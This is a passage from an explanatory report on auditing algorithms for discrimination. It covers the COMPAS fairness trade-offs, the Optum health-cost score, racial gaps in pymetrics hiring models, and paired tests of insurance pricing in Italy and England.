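A designer can choose which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculates that changing only the results for Black defendants to equalize both the PPV and the false positive rate would raise their false negative rate from 28 to around 70 percent, so the score would miss most of those who reoffend. The designer could instead equalize both error rates and let the PPV differ, for instance by using a separate cutoff for each race. If the false positive rate were 30 percent and the false negative rate 35 percent for everyone, about 70 percent of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 58 percent of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may be the best choice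 in some cases. But a judge who knew about the difference would have a reason to treat two people with the same label differently because of their race.

### The same conflict without a cutoff

Courts see a score from 1 to 10 as well as a label, so it matters whether the conflict comes only from drawing a line between low and higher risk. It doesn't, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved. They consider scores that are probabilities and set three conditions:

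- Calibration: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30 percent reoffend.
- Balance for people who don't reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for people who do reoffend: their average score is the same in both groups.

They show that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have the same base rate or the score predicts perfectly. The core of the proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. The balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its base rate, so in each group:

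*p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If *p* differs between the groups, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation in both groups only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. Everyone who will reoffend then has a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score always meets all three conditions, though such a score may be useless.

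Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS ranks about 70 percent of pairs correctly, so it is far from perfect. The theorem also applies to human decision-makers, so replacing the score with a judge's estimates would not remove the conflict.

Calibration and equal PPV are easy to confuse. A calibrated score can still have a different PPV in each group, because the higher-risk label covers every score from 5 to 10. If a larger share of one group's flagged members have 9s and 10s, a larger share of them will reoffend, even though each score corresponds to the same risk in every group. An auditor who finds a small gap in PPV, like the 63 and 59 percent in ProPublica's original file, should check the individual scores before concluding that the score is miscalibrated.

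Equalizing selection rates can also conflict with equalizing error rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) shows that a system can have equal selection rates and equal error rates only if the base rates are equal or the system classifies people at random. This matters in hiring, where the four-fifths rule compares selection rates.

All these results treat the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops that assumption and finds that the conflict between predictive value and error rates can disappear if an authority changes what happens to people after they are classified and people adjust their behaviour in response. A legislature might be able to use this result, but it doesn't help an auditor, whose records describe what people did under the existing rules.

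### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The main argument for comparing error rates is that they show who bears the mistakes. When the people in one group who never reoffend receive higher scores than their counterparts in another, they have done nothing to deserve it, as Kleinberg and colleagues put the case. Chouldechova translates the gap into penalties. Suppose a court gives everyone with a low score the minimum penalty and everyone with a higher score the maximum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference between the races is then:

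(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for Black defendants − FPR for white defendants)

If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, ProPublica's rates imply that, among defendants who don't reoffend, Black defendants would spend about two and a half months longer in custody on average than white defendants.

Longer criminal records explain only part of the gap. Chouldechova found that it persisted among people with few prior offences, including those charged only with a misdemeanour. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this ratio to 1.7. But the regression assumes that age has a linear effect, so it may still attribute some of the effect of youth to race, the fault that Rudin and colleagues found in ProPublica's model.

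How much a false positive matters depends on what the court does with the score. US federal probation officers use a different score from COMPAS to direct people to services that might keep them from reoffending. If a high score brings help, mistakes harm the people wrongly marked as low risk, who miss out on that help.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates are a poor test of discrimination in any setting. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they depend on how risk is distributed within each group.

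Suppose the algorithm's estimates for the 200 invented borrowers described earlier were exactly right, so that everyone marked high risk had a 60 percent chance of default and everyone marked low risk had a 20 percent chance. The lender would be treating equally risky people alike. The false positive rate would still be 33 percent in group A and 14 percent in group B, only because half of group A and a quarter of group B had the higher risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Discrimination would appear as a stricter threshold for one group, but error rates also depend on the risks of people far from the threshold.

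Forcing false positive rates to be equal has drawbacks too. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each Broward defendant's risk of a new arrest for a violent crime and assumed that the best policy was to detain everyone above 25 percent. The least harmful way to equalize the rates would be to raise the threshold to 31 percent for Black defendants and lower it to 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper prints these two numbers the other way round, but its argument works only in this order.) A court would then release a Black defendant with a 30 percent risk and detain a white defendant with an 18 percent risk. They argue that white defendants would be detained needlessly and Black communities would suffer more violence, since the victim of a violent crime usually knows the offender.

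A false positive rate can also fall for bad reasons. When Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately blurred the differences between low-risk and high-risk Black defendants, the Black false positive rate fell to the white rate only once the score ranked Black defendants barely better than chance. They also imagined prosecutors charging many more low-risk Black people with minor drug offences. If judges released these people before trial, there would be more Black defendants who don't reoffend, and the Black false positive rate would fall even though the policy had harmed Black people.

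These arguments show that a gap in error rates doesn't by itself prove that a court or a vendor applied a stricter standard to one group, but they don't show that the gap is harmless. The single threshold is fair only if a mistake harms everyone about equally, and Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detention may do more harm to some people, such as single parents, or to Black defendants in general. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (2020) points to another assumption, that the choice of rule doesn't affect whether people commit crimes.

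A simpler version of the objection goes too far. In *The COMPAS case*, Rodà (2025) invents a score that flags 20 people in each of two groups of 100 and is wrong about five of them in each. Forty people reoffend in one group and 20 in the other, so the false positive rates are 8.3 and 6.3 percent. Rodà calls the score fair by design and concludes that it is fallacious to infer discrimination from false positive rates. But the score misses 25 of the 40 reoffenders in one group and only five of the 20 in the other, so calling it fair assumes that it should be judged only by the people it flags. Rodà also suggests that the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward is high because there were few non-reoffenders, not because there were many false positives. But 22 percent of all Black defendants had a higher-risk score and no new arrest, compared with 14 percent of white defendants.

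Calibration is also an imperfect test for discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who live mostly in postcodes with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often, the scores are perfectly calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse many Black applicants who would have repaid. An auditor who tests only for calibration would miss this, but could catch it by checking whether the bank ignored information that helps predict who will repay.

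COMPAS scores overstated women's risk in Broward. Corbett-Davies and Goel put the gap at about two points, since women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. Anyone who accepts the vendor's defense of COMPAS on race, that its scores mean the same for everyone, should also object to the county using one version for both sexes.

### Arrests are not crimes

Both sides counted new arrests, which are only a rough measure of new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes in 2015. The greatest danger for an audit is that police may catch offenders of one race more often than those of another.

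If police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, that would undermine the vendor's defence as well as ProPublica's criticism. Suppose half of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants with a certain score are arrested again, so the score looks calibrated, but police catch 80 percent of Black reoffenders and only 60 percent of white reoffenders. Leaving aside wrongful arrests, the true reoffending rate is 50/80, or 63 percent, for Black defendants and 50/60, or 83 percent, for white defendants. The same score would then correspond to different risks of reoffending, and judges who relied on it would be too severe with Black defendants relative to white ones.

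Unequal policing could explain the whole difference in base rates. On ProPublica's original figures, the true reoffending rates would be equal if police caught white reoffenders about 77 percent as often as Black reoffenders. The mathematical conflict would then disappear for predictions of crime, but not for predictions of arrest. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably varies by type of offence.

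Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that police are substantially more likely to arrest Black and Hispanic drug offenders than white ones. They consider arrests for violence more trustworthy, because the racial mix of people arrested resembles the mix that victims describe. One study they cite found white offenders somewhat more likely to be arrested for robbery and assault. But *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) finds that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race, so limiting an audit to violence reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee a neutral measure. The base rates would also still differ, since 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants in Broward had a new arrest for violence.

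Auditors can at least test how much bias in the arrest data it would take to reverse their conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does this for COMPAS and for a risk score built on Pennsylvania sentencing data. The auditor tries different amounts of bias instead of assuming equal policing. If a plausible amount would reverse the result, the audit is weak evidence for either side.

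The records also show only what happened after the court's actual decision, while a judge wants to know what a defendant would do if released. ProPublica counted two years outside jail, which Corbett-Davies and Goel consider a reasonable approach. But detention may itself make people more likely to reoffend, in which case a high score that led to detention would have made the reoffending it predicted more likely.

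This problem is smaller in lending, where a missed payment is itself the event the lender cares about. It comes up again in health care when an algorithm uses cost as a stand-in for illness.

### What to declare before measuring

The Broward data can support either ProPublica's headline or Northpointe's, so an auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results and justify the choice by how the score is used. If a high score can keep someone in jail, the auditor needs false positive rates. If a high score brings help, false negative rates matter more. To test the vendor's claim that a score means the same for everyone, the auditor needs to check calibration at each score.

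The auditor also has to state how the outcome is defined and over what period it is measured. "Any new arrest within two years" and "a new arrest for violence" have different base rates and can be affected by different policing biases. The auditor also has to state the cutoff, preferably reporting results for more than one, and the groups compared, since comparing only Black and white defendants hides the problem with women's scores.

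Auditors also benefit from deciding in advance how large a difference will count as a finding. Flores and colleagues criticized ProPublica for treating a result with a *p*-value of 0.0578 as evidence that the score worked differently by race. (A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real one.) They thought a limit of 0.001 was more suitable for a sample of more than 10,000 people, because even trivial differences can meet the usual limit of 0.05 in a sample that size. They thought it would be better still to report the size of the difference with a margin of error.

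Auditors can compare a measure across groups without holding that the algorithm must make it equal. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) considers error rates meaningful but would use any fairness measure only to diagnose possible discrimination in the wider process, never as a target for the algorithm. He adds that even equal error rates across groups would not settle whether a court should detain people for crimes they have not committed.

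An audit report should give each group's base rate and its counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, whichever measure the auditor chooses. Readers who prefer another measure can then calculate it.

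## Later audits of real decisions in health care and hiring

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute checked the score against arrests, the outcome Northpointe had designed it to predict. In 2019, an audit of a score used by US hospitals found that the vendor had designed it to predict the wrong outcome. In 2026, an audit of a hiring system found racial gaps that disappear when results are averaged across jobs.

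### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, hospitals use commercial scores to help choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues tested one of the most widely used scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (*Science*, October 2019). Their co-author Sendhil Mullainathan had also worked on the CV experiment and on the proof that calibration conflicts with balanced errors.

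The researchers did not need the vendor's permission because they worked with a large academic hospital that used the score. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, and had each patient's scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the patient's later costs and medical records. They also knew what the vendor had trained the algorithm to predict. They contacted the vendor only after finishing the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

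This hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th.

The researchers used a form of calibration test. With *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome, a fair score should satisfy:

average *Y* of Black patients with score *R* = average *Y* of white patients with score *R*

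The score passed when the outcome *Y* was cost but failed when it was illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

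The vendor had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical spending. Race was not an input, but among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average. An accurate forecast of spending therefore made Black patients look healthier than they were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other causes for the spending gap, such as difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors.

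A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too, because patients generally have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year, compared with 4.9), so the count may have missed more of their illnesses. That would make the true gap wider than the measured one.

### From 17.7 to 46.5 percent

The study's best-known figure is an estimate of how many more Black patients a fair score would select. Among patients above the 97th percentile, 17.7 percent were Black. The researchers replaced white patients just above this cutoff with sicker Black patients from just below it until the next two patients to swap were equally ill. This raised the Black share to 46.5 percent.

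The simulated result measures the gap, but no hospital could expect to reach it by buying a better score, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a score can only predict, and never added sick white patients from below the cutoff. To see what a different score would do, the researchers trained three algorithms on the same hospital's data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the 3 percent of patients whom each algorithm ranked highest.

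| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients. Those patients accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending instead of 16.5 percent, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, attribute the rise to 46.5 percent to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the experiment that made this replacement reached only 26.7 percent. Their broader argument still holds. They describe the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and want auditors to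 ask who chose the objective and what the alternatives were.

Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from the same score bands would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have given 26.9 percent. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with a small improvement, but they report a *p*-value of 0.83 for the difference between 19.2 and 18.3, so that difference is not evidence of an improvement.

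### How the vendor and New York responded

The study did not name the vendor, but Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and the product as Impact Pro. When the researchers shared their findings, the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then trained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training method, and the excess fell 84 percent to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

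In public, Optum was less accommodating. It called the study's conclusions "misleading" and argued that health systems choose patients using much more than cost, Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. That may be true of some hospitals, but the one in the study identified the highest-scoring patients by score alone, and doctors' choices barely changed the racial mix.

New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared. They told the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims* (Becker's Hospital Review). They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

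### Four million job applications

Hospitals hold medical records that can reveal a flawed score. In hiring, by contrast, an employer usually sees only its own applicants, and applicants see only their own rejections. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) overcame this limit with records provided by a vendor, pymetrics. They covered 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

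The data agreement gave pymetrics 30 days to review a paper before publication. Pymetrics could demand the removal of confidential company information and delay publication by another 30 days to file a patent, but it could not veto the findings. The researchers could not share the data and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement's end. Their access expired on 31 December 2025, so nobody else can check the analysis unless pymetrics releases the data again.

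Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning. For each client, the company trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their play resembles the employees'. Applicants who score above 0.5 are rated "recommend", and those who score below it are rated "do not recommend". Some clients see finer grades, but the researchers used these two categories, as pymetrics advised.

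On average, the models recommended 58.2 percent of applicants. The researchers could not see what employers did next, but they treated the remaining applicants as rejected because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications and few employers could read them all.

### Why pooling the jobs hides the gap

For a position to count as having an adverse impact on a group, Bommasani and colleagues required it to fail two tests. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, as in the four-fifths rule, and the gap had to be too large to put down to chance. For the second test they used a *z*-test. Let *s*₁ and *n*₁ be the selection rate and number of applicants in the most selected group, and *s*₂ and *n*₂ the same for the group of interest. The pooled selection rate is:

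*p* = (*s*₁*n*₁ + *s*₂*n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

and the test statistic is:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

The denominator is the gap that random variation would typically produce. A *z* of 1.96 or more meets the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

Across all applications together, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants. That is a ratio of 0.90, which passes. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published pooled figures of this kind and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, and an average over many jobs can look quite different from the jobs themselves. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two positions:

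| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Financial analyst | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 160 of 300 (53%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.89 |

The analyst job fails both tests, with a ratio of 0.67 and a *z* of 2.83, but it passes when pooled with the customer service job. Even treatment of customer service applicants does not help Black applicants for the analyst job.

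Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, uses a different example, a hypothetical tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two gaps cancel out when the jobs are pooled. This can happen, but very few positions in the pymetrics data had an adverse impact on white applicants, so the dilution shown in the table above probably explains more of what pooling hid.

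Pooling can also create a false gap. One job's model might recommend 80 percent of every group, and another's 40 percent. If 80 of 100 white applicants choose the first job and 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the second, the pooled rates are 72 and 48 percent, a ratio of 0.67, although neither model treats the groups differently. An auditor who has only pooled figures can't tell whether the vendor is better or worse than it looks. The official guidance on New York City's audit law nevertheless appears to let vendors merge data from several employers.

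### The results for each position

The researchers tested only positions with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, so the numbers in this table are well below 1,746.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
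| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction is necessary because anyone who runs hundreds of tests will get some failures by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the *p*-values from all *m* tests from smallest to largest. It then finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, where *k* is its place in the list, and accepts that result and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to at most 5 percent. The researchers point out that an agency investigating a single employer might still care about the uncorrected result.

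Even after the correction, the test can exaggerate gaps because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and that group sometimes did best by luck. But this affects every group. Hispanic applicants were about as numerous as Black applicants, so their results should have been about as noisy, yet only six positions had an adverse impact on them, compared with 82 for Black applicants. Luck cannot easily explain that difference.

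The affected positions were popular, receiving 39,986 applications from Black people, or 25.9 percent of all applications by Black people in the data. Of Black applicants, 30.7 percent applied to at least one of these positions. (The Stanford summary mistakenly gives 26 percent as the share of applicants rather than applications.) For Asian people, the figures were 14.7 percent of applications and 18.5 percent of applicants. If applications to these positions from both groups had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, about 40,800 more would have gone forward.

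Differences between the sexes were small overall, with an adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. The results were worse when race and sex were combined. Black women sent 43.8 percent of their applications to positions with an adverse impact on Black women in particular.

Nearly 60 percent of applicants had no race on record. The researchers expect their results to be underestimates because they left out many affected people and many positions with too few answers to test. The number of people affected is indeed too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if the people or employers with missing data differ from the rest. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about race, so much of the missing data may come from those that didn't allow the question. If so, the main doubt is whether the employers that allowed it are typical.

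The researchers also had no information about how well anyone did the job, so they can't say whether the people the models rejected would have been good employees, or whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. The results also don't describe what pymetrics sells now, because the data end in 2022, when another company acquired pymetrics. The current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

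### The audit that pymetrics passed

Five years before these results, pymetrics had passed an audit. In 2020 it paid Northeastern University to examine its code, and the results appeared in 2021. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, calls this a cooperative audit because the company helped the outside auditors. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper says that they did not alter the audit's methods or results. The company paid the university in full before receiving the findings. It had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors could discuss it publicly, and the auditors had final control over what they wrote.

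The auditors had far more than black-box access. They read the source code and the files for seven completed models, including the full data for one. Pymetrics had picked five of the other six at random, and the last came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness tests.

The auditors confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not receive race or sex as an input. They then tried to sabotage the process with manipulated data about a client's employees, as a dishonest client might. Every attempt produced a model that either failed the fairness check or legitimately passed it. The software did not stop a careless data scientist from skipping the check, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a colleague, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

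They also found that people from different groups played the games differently. Depending on the statistical test, between 30 and 47 percent of the 64 measurements taken from the games differed significantly between men and women. Significant differences also appeared in 18 to 33 percent of the comparisons between racial groups. The measurements can therefore act as a proxy for race or sex.

The company could pass in 2020 and still have 82 failing positions in the later study because Wilson and colleagues checked the models before anyone used them on applicants. The company tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each protected group. People who apply for a particular job at a particular bank may play quite differently from that group, so a model that barely passes the company's test can fail on them. Wilson and colleagues recognized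 this risk. They were partly reassured by the company's promise to retest models on real applicants and replace any that failed, but the contract put those later tests outside the audit. It also excluded combinations of race and sex, the choice of the four-fifths rule as the standard, and whether the games predict job performance.

In a 2023 white paper, pymetrics compares an AI audit to the safety tests on a new car before anyone drives it. The comparison fits the 2020 audit, which could show that the company followed its own procedure but gave no evidence about the outcome for real applicants. The later study does not show whether the company's retests missed the failing models or caught them only after thousands of people had applied.

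### Rejected by every employer

When many employers use one vendor, an applicant whom the vendor's models rate poorly may have trouble finding work anywhere. Bommasani and colleagues call this dependence on a single supplier an algorithmic monoculture. They counted the people who applied for several positions and were recommended for none.

Some of these people would exist even if every decision were independent. For someone who applies to *k* positions with selection rates *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the chance of getting nothing would be:

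(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

If every model independently rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data, about 3 percent of people who applied four times would be rejected every time, but 10 percent were. The researchers' own baseline uses each position's actual selection rate, and the observed rate of total rejection exceeded that baseline at every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected by all of them. That widely reported figure is based on only 522 people, about 20 of whom were rejected by all ten, while the figure for four applications is based on 35,712 people.

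Repeated rejection happens partly because the vendor stores a person's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, so one poor performance can count against all of those applications. In 42 cases, different employers shared the same model, which guaranteed an applicant an identical score from each. But few people applied to two such employers, so most of the repeated rejection must come from separate models that weigh the same games in similar ways.

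An algorithm can be run again on the same person, which is impossible with a human recruiter. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 models. Because real people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers then drew positions at random from a narrower set for each person, made up of the models they had originally faced and any others that shared an applicant with those. It took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

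These findings do not prove that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections, because ten employers with ten different vendors might also reject the same weak candidate. To address this objection, Bommasani and colleagues used data from an experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani's team grouped applications with the same name and other key details as if one person had sent them. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. Of the invented people who applied four times, 28.9 percent heard nothing, compared with a predicted 33.3 percent, and over the whole dataset the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

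Differences between the two studies weaken the comparison. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, so the experiment contained no weak candidates for every company to reject. Real applicants vary in how appealing they are, so their rejections would probably cluster to some extent no matter who screened them. The experiment also measured callbacks for entry-level jobs, while pymetrics screened people for jobs up to director level. A fairer comparison would follow the same real applicants through employers that share a vendor and employers that do not.

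## Tests with invented applicants and customers

Hospital records and job applications describe real people, who differ in many ways besides race or sex. An auditor who can submit requests to an algorithm can avoid this problem by inventing people who differ only in the trait being tested. Researchers once used the same method, called a paired test, on landlords and employers. It suits websites and language models because they can answer thousands of requests within days.

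### How a paired test works

The auditor writes a profile, copies it, and changes one sign of group membership in the copy, such as the name or place of birth. The auditor submits both versions in random order, records the results, and repeats this with many other profiles. The average difference in results within pairs estimates the effect of the changed detail.

Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of CVs to a program that marks each CV yes or no. One CV in each pair has a typically white name and the other a typically Black name.

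| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
|---|---|---|
| White name: yes | 540 | 50 |
| White name: no | 30 | 380 |

The program accepts 590 CVs with white names and 570 with Black names, a gap of 2 percentage points. In 920 pairs both CVs got the same answer, so the gap comes entirely from the other 80. If neither group had an advantage, those 80 would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how uneven the split is, where *b* and *c* are the two counts:

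χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Here that is 19²/80, or 4.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. The *z*-test used on the pymetrics data would not detect this gap, because it treats the two sets of CVs as unrelated. It gives a *z* of 0.9, below the required 1.96. Matching the CVs removes the variation between strong and weak applicants, which would otherwise hide a small effect.

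The impact ratio is 0.97, so this program would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. A paired test can detect that a name matters even when the effect is far too small to count as adverse impact under that rule.

Assigning names to applications at random matters as much as matching the applicants. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) describe an assignment mistake in a side experiment of their own. Applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but those names were on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

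### Car insurance in Italy

Italian insurers ask drivers for their sex and place of birth on their websites. EU law forbids insurers to set premiums by sex. Birthplace became an issue in 2010, when a Tunisian citizen who had lived in Italy since 1992 sued an insurer over a 30 percent surcharge based on his citizenship. One company defended charging foreign-born drivers more by arguing that birthplace indicated where they had learned to drive. In 2014 the national insurance regulator asked companies to stop considering country of birth.

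Fabris, Mishler and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, checked whether they had stopped. In July 2020 they requested quotes for 2,160 invented drivers from a popular comparison website. The drivers varied in sex, birthplace, age, city of residence, car, annual mileage and claims history. For each combination of the other features, the researchers submitted all 12 versions of sex and birthplace in random order, then repeated the first request. These repeats show how much a quote changes when nothing about the driver does. (Because of a design error, the researchers made the repeats for only 71 of the 180 sets.)

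They collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies. *Testing software for non-discrimination* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2025) repeated the audit in 2024 with 7,680 requests, which produced quotes from six companies. It used Morocco and China as birthplaces instead of Romania, Ghana and Laos, because Moroccans and Chinese form Italy's largest African and Asian communities. The table gives the median surcharge compared with an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

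| Birthplace | 2020, cheapest quote | 2020, average of five cheapest | 2024, cheapest quote | 2024, average of five cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | €10 | €7 | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €27 | €53 | €29 | €113 |
| Romania | €17 | €39 | – | – |
| Ghana | €57 | €84 | – | – |
| Laos | €56 | €78 | – | – |
| Morocco | – | – | €125 | €252 |
| China | – | – | €103 | €128 |

In extreme cases in 2020, Italian car insurers quoted a driver born in Laos €1,000 more than one born in Milan. Only 69 citizens of Laos lived in Italy, so no insurer could have had enough claims from them to estimate their risk. Four of the nine companies appeared not to use sex or birthplace at all, which makes it hard to argue that insurers need that information.

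An auditor who checks only the median gap can miss price differences between men and women. The median difference was zero in both audits, but in 2020 the average of the five cheapest quotes differed by no more than €5 in only 39 percent of male–female pairs, compared with 89 percent of identical repeats. Changing the driver's sex often changed the price, but the differences cancelled out because some favoured women and others favoured men.

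Some of the largest price differences arose because a company didn't quote at all. Fabris and colleagues found that in 84 percent of the pairs where the cheapest quote most favoured the man (the top 5 percent), the company that gave him that quote was missing from the woman's results. Drivers with riskier profiles also saw fewer quotes, an average of 7.1 at age 18 compared with 9.8 at age 32, although Italian law obliges insurers to offer cover to every driver. To check whether the comparison site was causing the price gaps, the researchers collected 288 quotes from one insurer's own website and found that sex and birthplace affected prices there too.

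These medians give every invented driver equal weight, although few real customers are 18 or have the worst claims record. They therefore show that birthplace affects quotes, but not how much foreign-born drivers in Italy overpay on average. The mix of profiles and companies also changed between the two audits, so the larger surcharge for people born in Naples may not mean that insurers now treat them worse.

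Customers would struggle to check for themselves whether their birthplace affects the price of their insurance. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, one driver says that insurers' systems already hold the personal details linked to a customer's tax code, so customers can't see what they would be charged if they had been born elsewhere.

### Names, postcodes and the cost of claims

Most insurers do not ask about ethnicity, so an auditor has to signal it indirectly. In 2021 the charity Citizens Advice commissioned 649 test requests for car insurance in England, using six invented customers and eight postcodes. Changing the customer's name made no statistically significant difference to the quotes, according to Insurance Business. But The Independent's *Motorists paying 'ethnicity penalty' for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* reported that quotes were at least £280 a year higher in postcodes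 where more than half the population came from ethnic minorities. The charity's report, *Discriminatory pricing* (2022), called this gap between areas an "ethnicity penalty".

The insurer Direct Line replied in Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* that two people with the same postcode and risk profile would pay the same whatever their names. The test supports this but doesn't show whether the postcode is a fair measure of risk or a proxy for ethnicity.

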